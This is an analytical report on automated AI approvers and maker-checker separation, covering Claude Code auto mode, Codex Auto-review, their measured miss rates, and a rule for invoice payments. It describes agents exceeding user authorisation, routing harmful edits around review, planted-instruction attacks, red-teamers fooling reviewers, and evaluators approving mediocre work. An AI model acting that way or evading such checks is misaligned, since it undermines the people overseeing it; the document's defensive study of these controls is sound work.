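Developers already use AI products to review AI-written code on a large scale. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records and found 248,641 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that one AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 that received both kinds of review.

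Most of the same-product reviews came from GitHub's Copilot, which reviewed about 96% of its own pull requests that received an AI review. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, same-product cases rose from 40 to 57,080, and cross-product cases rose from 57 to 25,492.

If products simply waved through their own work, they might be expected to comment on it less. Three of the four products with enough data in both groups commented more:

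| Reviewer | Comments per pull request from other products | Comments per pull request from the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

The differences in the averages came mainly from a minority of pull requests with many comments. For a typical pull request, the difference was small or negligible. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the two groups on the size of the changes, the programming language or the type of project, so the groups could also differ in these ways. More comments from a reviewer might mean more faults in the code, more false alarms or a longer change.

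The comparison is also between products rather than models. Two products can use the same model, and one product can use several, so a cross-product review may still come from the model that wrote the code. A reviewer could also leave eight comments on style and overlook a security hole. The records don't show which pull requests contained bugs, so nobody can calculate how many bugs the reviewers missed.

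Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment that would fill both gaps. Researchers would plant bugs and security faults in realistic pull requests, then compare how many a reviewer catches when it uses the same model as the author, a related model or an unrelated one. The miss rate would still be off-policy because the faults were planted, so the experiment would also need bugs that the authoring model made itself.

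## Automated approvers in Claude Code and Codex

Most AI reviews on GitHub are comments, which a developer can ignore. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, have automated approvers that can stop an action before it happens. Both companies have published error rates for these approvers.

By default, Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stop paying close attention. Users who tire of the requests can switch off permission checks entirely, but then nothing stops a dangerous command. Auto mode is a compromise in which a language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, makes the decision.

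### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's code, stored on the developer's computer, a shared server, or both. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. If the developer meant only the local branches, the command could destroy colleagues' work. Anthropic adapted this example from its log of internal incidents.

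The proposed command goes through up to four steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** If the user has set a rule that denies such commands or requires a prompt, Anthropic's software applies it before the classifier runs. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, as do actions that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost anything, such as one permitting every Python program.
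2. **File edits.** Changes to files inside the project folder run without review, because the developer can inspect them later through version control.
3. **Quick check.** Everything else, including the delete command, goes to the classifier. It answers yes or no with a single token, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the command runs.
4. **Careful check.** If the quick check flags the command, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. If it still objects, Claude Code blocks the command and tells the agent why.

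The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, for example, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including irreversible deletions, changes that make a system harder to monitor, and transfers of data to services the user never mentioned. The classifier then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from the server.

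After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, stop the agent and bring in the user. If no user is present, the process ends. This limit matters because the checker could miss the problem on any new attempt. Since a single block doesn't stop the agent, a false alarm usually leads only to a retry.

An agent can also delegate work to a subagent, which has its own conversation. There, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so a deletion the developer never requested would look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instructions when the agent delegates the work, while it can still compare them with the developer's request. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

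### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, along with the results of its tool calls, such as file contents and web pages.

The agent's prose could lead the classifier to a bad decision. If the agent wrote that all the branches on its list belonged to the developer, the classifier might treat that as true. The experiments on planted claims also suggest leaving out such assurances, and using a separate call for the verdict should limit self-attribution bias.

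Tool results pose a different risk because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. A classifier that never reads the page can't follow those instructions, but the agent might. A separate program therefore scans tool results before the agent sees them and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. When it received only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

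Withholding tool results from the classifier also removes evidence. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the name in a database or made it up. In the invoice example, the classifier would receive an instruction to pay the month's invoices and a £48,000 payment to some account. The forged notice couldn't deceive the classifier directly, but the classifier would have no supplier record to check the account number against.

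### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| | False alarms on employees' tool calls | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check removed about 95% of the quick check's false alarms. It also allowed about 11% of the overeager actions that the quick check had caught, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

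The 17% miss rate is 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If the classifier were equally good at checking the 50 bad payments in the earlier example, it would let 5 to 15 of them run.

The sample may also make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample contains no overeager actions that nobody noticed. But Claude actually made these mistakes, so they are better evidence for an on-policy miss rate than the invented leaks. The lower miss rate on the leaks doesn't show that invented mistakes are easier to catch, because leaking data is also a different kind of mistake from exceeding a user's instructions.

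In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. The user had authorised some tidying but had not agreed to overwrite the history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action too. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

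A payment checker could easily make the same mistake. Someone who asks for the month's invoices to be paid has consented to paying the supplier, but not to sending the money to a new account.

Anthropic describes 17% as a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but possibly a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

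### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure, 81%, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They tested auto mode on 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could cover, and whether they concerned a low-risk or a high-risk system. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change. For example, "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only the user's own jobs with that ticket number.

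The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model checked each one against the policy. A person reviewed 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 17 | 57 | 6 |
| Delete stored files | 84 | 78 | 4 | 1 |
| Delete branches | 22 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
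| Restart services | 4 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 111 | 22 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

Much of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never saw. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited a project file that listed them instead. This had the same effect in the simulation, but auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder. Such edits made up 51 of the 115 misses. If *u* is the share of unsafe actions that skip review and *m*ᵣ is the miss rate on those that the classifier reviews, then the miss rate of the whole system is

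*m* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*ᵣ.

Here *u* is 51/142, or 36%, and *m*ᵣ is 64/91, or 70%, which gives the 81%. Even with a perfect classifier, the system's miss rate would have been 36%.

The choice of cases helps explain why the remaining 70% is still far above 17%. Ji and colleagues deliberately paired authorised and unauthorised items whose names differed by a few characters. Anthropic's 52 cases arose in ordinary work, and each was conspicuous enough for someone to refuse or flag it. To tell whether a job belongs to the user or a colleague, a checker may need to see the list of jobs, but Anthropic withholds that kind of tool result from its checker. Ji and colleagues say that the two miss rates aren't directly comparable and that theirs doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

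The classifier also seemed to react more to the size of an action than to its target. Its miss rate was 94% for requests that named a single item and 78% for the broadest requests, although the confidence intervals overlap and the mix of tasks also changed. It was more cautious on high-risk systems, but not much better at telling which actions to block. Its miss rate was 88% on low-risk systems and 75% on high-risk ones, while its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

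Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the requests safely with auto mode and 29.7% without permission checks. The safe completion rate improved only for restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%. The classifier blocked one unsafe action on that task, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

### Harm that a command doesn't reveal

Some commands are harmful even though they are exactly what the user requested. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and auto mode allowed the command. The tool deployed the project but also overwrote one of its source files.

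Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks of this kind, in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark, in which an agent could leak passwords, delete data or weaken security. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash. They ran auto mode with its own rules but replaced Anthropic's classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results don't measure Anthropic's classifier.

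Under auto mode, 14.8% of the SABER tasks and 62.7% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm. With no approver, the figures were 19.7% and 71.6%, although those runs apparently used different software to connect the agent to the computer.

Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's check with their own method, Caper, keeping Claude Code, the agent and the approver model the same. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts. The approver reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep the changes or undo them. Harm fell to 10.0% on the SABER tasks and 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks.

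Another test, outside Claude Code, measured what the report of effects adds. An approver that read the whole conversation but had no report blocked commands in 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked commands in only 1.0% of the safe twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. When the model had to predict the effects by reading the files, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but it still blocked commands in 61.8% of the safe twins, evidently because a prediction left it too uncertain to approve harmless commands.

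In these experiments, the maker and the checker came from different developers, so they should have shared fewer errors than two instances of one model. This did not help much when the harm lay in a file the checker hadn't read. Caper can supply the missing evidence because it can undo a command whose effects stay within the isolated copy, but it can't undo a bank transfer.

### The same command in Codex

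Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands. Network access is off by default. Deleting branches from a server requires the network, so the agent has to request permission. OpenAI's Auto-review sends the request to a separate Codex agent instead of the user.

The reviewer reads a shortened transcript and the exact request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the transcript usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, although it rarely does. It could therefore see a list of branches and their owners, which auto mode's classifier couldn't. But it also reads material that Anthropic withholds from its classifier because an agent or an attacker might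 use it to influence the verdict.

If the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent to find a substantially safer approach or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by another route. Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive refusals, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

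*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely automated review interrupts the user. Of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

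In a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1%. This suggests a false alarm rate of about 0.9%, if the users were right to approve. Some users probably approved without looking closely, so a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to estimate a miss rate, so Trębacz and colleagues used existing and synthetic test cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also refused 99.3% of actions that followed an attacker's planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. This second refusal rate fell to 90.2% when they included deletions and data tampering, but they say most of the additional misses weren't serious.

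Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these figures can't be used to rank the two products because one comes from synthetic cases and the other from a small set of real ones. Auto-review's figure also covers only the actions that reach the reviewer, which is *m*ᵣ in the formula above. In Codex, as in Claude Code, a harmful edit inside the project folder needs no permission, so it would add to *u*.

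*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an independent test that came closer to a direct comparison. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With no approver, 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without an approver, the test provides very little evidence about auto mode's classifier. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate by about 69%.

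That effect is much smaller than one would expect from its 99.3% on synthetic attacks. These attacks may have been harder, or some of the harmful actions may not have needed the reviewer's permission. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so results for the new version could differ.

Red-teamers, who test a system by trying to defeat it, have misled such reviewers into approving actions they should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. They also don't regard it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage without leaving the sandbox.

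### Related models as maker and checker

When Anthropic published the March results, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent could run on either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, so the classifier was either another instance of the agent's model or a different model from the same family. Anthropic's newer documentation calls the classifier "a second model", which leaves unclear whether its weights differ from the agent's.

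Trębacz and colleagues justify using a separate agent for Auto-review on the grounds that the two agents have different jobs. The main agent is trained to finish the task, so it may treat a request for permission as an obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether an action should run. The reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking, another OpenAI model. Its different job may well change its decisions, but it could still make some of the same errors as the main agent.

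OpenAI is more explicit about its code reviewer, which comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a project). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's code-writing and code-reviewing models as "the same underlying model with different tasks". By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

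OpenAI trained the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. Access to the whole project and the ability to run code helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. Missing some bugs to avoid false alarms is reasonable for a tool that advises developers, but a payment checker would probably need to accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors.

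The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Developers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

These percentages measure how often developers found a comment worth acting on, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. Suppose two batches of code each contain 100 bugs, and the reviewer comments on 80 in one batch and 40 in the other. If developers fix half of the reported bugs in each batch, the percentage is 50% for both.

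A second experiment measured how many known bugs the reviewer found. It consistently found a larger share in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to reason. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find. An earlier version of the reviewer had flagged the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test couldn't include bugs that OpenAI's reviewers had always missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no clean, direct way to measure whether the model's checks on its own code are weaker.

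None of these reports isolates the effect of using a related model as the checker. Ji and colleagues tested an agent on Sonnet 4.6 when the classifier probably ran on the same model, but they didn't repeat the test with another classifier. Wu and colleagues used a checker from another developer, but they didn't compare it with one from the agent's own family. The experiment that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose for code reviews could also isolate this effect if it used harmful actions that the agent had actually proposed.

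### Comparison with human approval

Auto mode replaces a human approver, so its miss rate also needs a human benchmark. Anthropic published one in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester decided.

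The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that 800 commands got past the tester but not auto mode, and six got past auto mode but not the tester. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.09, so the second check adds so little mainly because the testers approved nearly everything.

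The testers also became less attentive during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

The comparison favours auto mode in some ways. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Developers might read a command more carefully when their own database is at risk, but people approve 97% of permission requests in real use, so many may not read closely there either. The planted commands were also obvious, whereas Claude's real overeager actions tend to look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal, and auto mode missed 17% of those. The study reports no false alarm rate for either side, although the March results suggest that auto mode didn't achieve its 89% by blocking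 everything.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, these rates also don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

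Anthropic has strengthened auto mode's classifier since March, after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with synthetic attacks. In a second round of testing by Apollo, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and others that it had kept back. Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now also sees which changes the developer hasn't yet saved to the project's history. Claude Code supplies these facts, so the classifier gets some of the evidence it lacked without reading the agent's account of it.

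Anthropic also addressed mistaken consent for one kind of harm, sending code or secrets to an outside service. Under the new rules, the classifier should never approve this, even if the user asks for it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The August announcement didn't include a new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it's unclear how much these changes would improve on the 17%.

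On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone who reviews only those changes would face far fewer requests and might stay more alert, but the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

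## Separation rules for a checker that is a model

To stop its agent from approving its own payments, the accounts-payable company needs a rule that software can enforce. Companies usually enforce such rules with a policy engine, a program that allows or refuses each request by comparing it with written rules. The engine only has to compare two names when the maker and checker are employees, but it has to test several conditions when they are models, because a new session removes only one of the reasons a model may approve its own bad proposals.

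### Five conditions

| Condition | What the policy engine can test | Weakness it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different session | The checker's session took no earlier step on the invoice | Leniency toward actions in the model's own conversation | Shared errors and a preference for familiar text |
| No access to the maker's argument | The stored prompt contains only the payment and listed documents | Acceptance of the maker's unsupported claims | The same documents can mislead both models |
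| Different model family | A register lists different base models for maker and checker | Family preference and some shared errors | Errors common to most models, and the risk of a weaker checker |
| Evidence obtained independently | The evidence came through a channel the maker can't alter | Forged documents and gaps in the model's knowledge | The checker may misread or ignore the evidence |
| No power to execute | The checker's credentials can't send money | One session approving and sending a payment alone | A wrong approval still releases the money |

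If the policy engine writes the checker's prompt, the second condition is easy to test. The engine can fill a fixed template with the payment and the supporting documents, and keep a copy of the prompt. If the maker writes the prompt, the maker controls what information the checker receives.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much this control matters. They had 15 current models approve or refuse 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when they read only the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, but refused when they read the details of the email itself. Across all the harmful requests, the models refused 30% when they read the descriptions and 98% when they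 read the details. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they read the details, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages.

Showing the agent's explanation beside the exact payment details did no measurable harm. Removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. The checker therefore most needs to see the exact payment. But in these tests the details usually contradicted the user's request, so the explanation had little chance to mislead. If a payment is based on a forged notice, nothing in the file contradicts it, and the agent's assurance that it had verified the account could sway the checker. Withholding the explanation avoids that risk and has almost no downside.

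For the third condition, the company needs a register that groups models into families by base model, not by developer or product name. The engine should treat a model of unknown origin as part of the maker's family.

Evidence is independent only if the maker could not have chosen or altered it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that letting an agent report the results of its own action amounts to having it vouch for itself. Similarly, calling the phone number printed on a notice can't confirm that the notice is genuine. The number has to come from a record that existed before the notice arrived.

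The last condition limits what a compromised or mistaken checker can do. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, includes an arrangement in which no party both writes a program and runs it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) has one party propose an action, a second apply the rules, a third execute the action, and a fourth audit the records. Jing also cites a warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. The maker should therefore be unable to choose or instruct its checker, and the checker should be unable to return the decision to the maker.

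### A rule for the invoice payment

Nash and Poland's per-invoice rule stops anyone from taking two steps on the same invoice. The version below extends it to models. It covers payments above £10,000 and payments to accounts less than 90 days old, though a company could choose other limits. The payment service sends the money only if:

1. Two approvals name the exact payee, account number and amount.
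2. Neither approver took any other step on the invoice or the supplier's bank details, read the maker's argument, or has the power to send payments.
3. The approvals come from different parties. Each person is one party. Each model family is also one party, however many of its models or sessions approve, and the maker's family doesn't count.
4. If the account is less than 90 days old, the supplier has confirmed it through contact details older than the change.
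5. Nobody has changed the payment, the invoice, the order or the supplier's record since the first approval. Both approvals are less than 24 hours old and unused.
6. No denial on the invoice stands. Only a person who took no other step may lift a denial, and that person must record the new evidence for doing so.

European payment law has a precedent for the first and fifth clauses. When someone pays online, Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The European Banking Authority notes that the article doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and gives the IBAN (an international account number) as one option. The invoice rule needs the account number because a fraudster would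 leave the supplier's name unchanged.

Jing's tests show why the comparison has to cover the exact action. The first version of Jing's system checked only the agent's stated intention, so someone could change a file after its approval and the system would still run it. When the system also compared the file itself just before running it, it blocked 90% of such tampering, up from 61%. Making each approval valid only once raised the share of reused approvals that the system blocked from 78% to 100%.

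An unchanged payment can also become wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves an invoice payment, but the approval lapses when someone blocks the supplier. Their system marks an approval as used before acting, so a crash can't make the approval valid again. If a bank's reply gets lost, the system records the outcome as unknown and stops, since sending the payment again could pay the invoice twice.

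### A log that passes and one that fails

In the first log, the supplier really has changed banks. Family A is the maker's model family, and family B belongs to another developer.

| Time | Party | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:01 | Family A, session 11 | Changes the supplier's account to one ending 4417 |
| 09:02 | Family A, session 11 | Proposes £48,000 to that account |
| 09:40 | Clerk | Phones the supplier on a number from 2023, and the supplier confirms the account |
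| 09:41 | Family B, session 12 | Approves £48,000 to the account ending 4417 |
| 10:05 | Finance manager | Approves the same payment |
| 10:06 | Payment service | Marks both approvals as used and sends the money |

The account is new, so the fourth clause requires confirmation, and the clerk's call meets that requirement. One approval comes from a model in a different family from the maker's, and the other comes from a person. Both are for the same account and amount, and nothing has changed since the first approval. If someone had edited the supplier's account at 09:50, the model's approval would have lapsed and the payment service would have held the money.

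In the second log, the notice is a forgery:

| Time | Party | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:01 | Family A, session 21 | Changes the supplier's account to one ending 9930 |
| 09:02 | Family A, session 21 | Proposes £48,000 to that account |
| 09:03 | Family B, session 22 | Denies the payment because the notice came from an unfamiliar address |
| 09:05 | Family A, session 23 | Proposes £47,900 to the same account |
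| 09:06 | Family B, session 24 | Approves £47,900 |
| 09:07 | Family B, session 25 | Approves £47,900 |
| 09:08 | Payment service | Refuses to send the money |

A rule that compared only session identifiers would have allowed this payment, since two sessions other than the maker's approved the exact amount. Under the full rule, the two approvals count as one because they come from the same model family. The supplier also never confirmed the account, and the denial from 09:03 is still in effect.

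### Retries and recorded denials

In the second log, a maker gets a different answer by asking again. If each attempt independently had the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on real overeager actions, the chance of at least one wrongful approval in three attempts would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%.

The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same checker reads nearly the same material each time. The figures below all start from a 17% miss rate on the first attempt, but the patterns are invented:

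| How the attempts are related | Bad payments approved within three attempts, of 100 |
|---|---|
| The checker always repeats its first verdict | 17 |
| 10 payments always fool it, and it has a 7.8% chance of missing each of the other 90 every time | 29 |
| The attempts are independent | 43 |
| The maker improves its case, so the chance rises from 17% to 30% to 40% | 65 |

Retries are less dangerous when the checker gives the same verdict each time, but they become more dangerous if the maker learns from each denial. Explaining a refusal helps the maker correct an honest mistake, but it also shows the maker what to leave out next time.

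Measurements of how often models repeat their verdicts vary widely. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models, and for each one, three verdicts on the same request agreed at least 91% of the time. Jing asked three models to judge 150 cases five times each, with the randomness setting at zero, and the verdicts agreed on only 49% to 71% of cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, because five verdicts have more chances to differ than three and Jing's models could also ask for confirmation. A company would have to measure how consistent its own checker is.

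Auto mode and Codex both stop an agent after three consecutive denials. In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets this count, according to OpenAI. These limits keep an agent from looping, but it could still resubmit a bad payment the next day in a new session. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway merges identical requests and, after three denials, locks out whoever made them. The invoice rule is stricter, because a single denial holds the invoice until a person releases it.

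An approval should cover only one exact payment, but a denial should cover the whole invoice. If a denial covered only the exact payment, the maker could get around it by changing the amount from £48,000 to £47,900.

The policy engine can apply this rule only if the log contains every denial. A missing denial could release a payment, which is worse than the delay caused by a missing approval. Jing's log lost 10% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did. A lock that made the processes write one at a time stopped the losses.

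### Matching the rule to the stakes

Few actions justify two approvals and a phone call. The company could set its minimum requirements by how hard an action is to undo:

| Action | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Sorting an invoice into a category | A checker in a fresh context |
| Costly to undo | Cancelling an order that the supplier can reinstate | A fresh context, no access to the maker's argument, and a strong checker from another family |
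| Irreversible but routine | £200 to an account the company has paid for years | Fixed rules that match the amount to the order and the account to the file |
| Irreversible and unusual | £48,000 to a new account | The full rule, with outside confirmation and an attentive person |

The limits have to apply to running totals, or an agent could split a large payment into small ones. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway requires a new approval once a user reaches five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

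A fresh instance of the maker's own model can be a practical checker for reversible work. In 2026, an Anthropic engineer described a system, initially using Claude Opus 4.5, in which one agent built applications and another evaluated them. The evaluator used each application as a customer would, scored it against agreed criteria, and sent it back if it fell below the threshold on any of them.

The engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that separating the builder from the evaluator did not fix this by itself. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. It became more sceptical after the engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and revising its instructions. This was far easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

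The full system, which also included a planning agent, cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer cut the evaluation to one pass at the end and concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't do reliably alone. The account doesn't include a miss rate, and that rule suits work whose mistakes can be fixed later. It is less suited to payments, because a maker that handles 99% of them correctly could still send £48,000 to a fraudster.

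For irreversible actions, fixed rules have the advantage that persuasion can't overturn a refusal. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous operation, and they let 78% of such operations through, counting a request for confirmation as approval. In separate tests, Jing's system of fixed rules and a sandbox let 7.7% of bypass attempts succeed, compared with 98.3% with no protection in place. The system also blocked 11.1% of ordinary tasks.

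A person is useful as the last check only if the request shows the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only the earlier step reveals the problem. A request to pay £48,000 to "the account on file" would be just as misleading if the agent had put that account on file a minute earlier.

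Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

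The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The volunteers took about twice as long with either one as with the short description, and even with the best display they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The finance manager should therefore see the account's age and the record of the phone call beside the amount. The payment service should still enforce the other clauses after the manager approves.

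### Objections to a second model family

Using a second model family costs more, but the model fees are small. The 6,120 decisions in Kodathala and colleagues' experiment cost $8.48, or about 0.14 cents each. Jing paid an average of 22 cents per decision, and the most expensive model cost 400 times as much as the cheapest. Even 22 cents is negligible for a £48,000 payment, and false alarms are likely to cost much more.

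The second family may also be a worse checker. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (a different Jing), tested this with AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark of whether automated reviewers respect permissions. One part contains 1,215 test requests with formal access rules, so a policy engine can compute the right answers. The three reviewers were Qwen3.5-9B, the larger Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, an OpenAI model built to apply written policies. The researchers then calculated what would happen if two reviewers both had to approve:

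| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Valid requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Safeguard | 11 | 503 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

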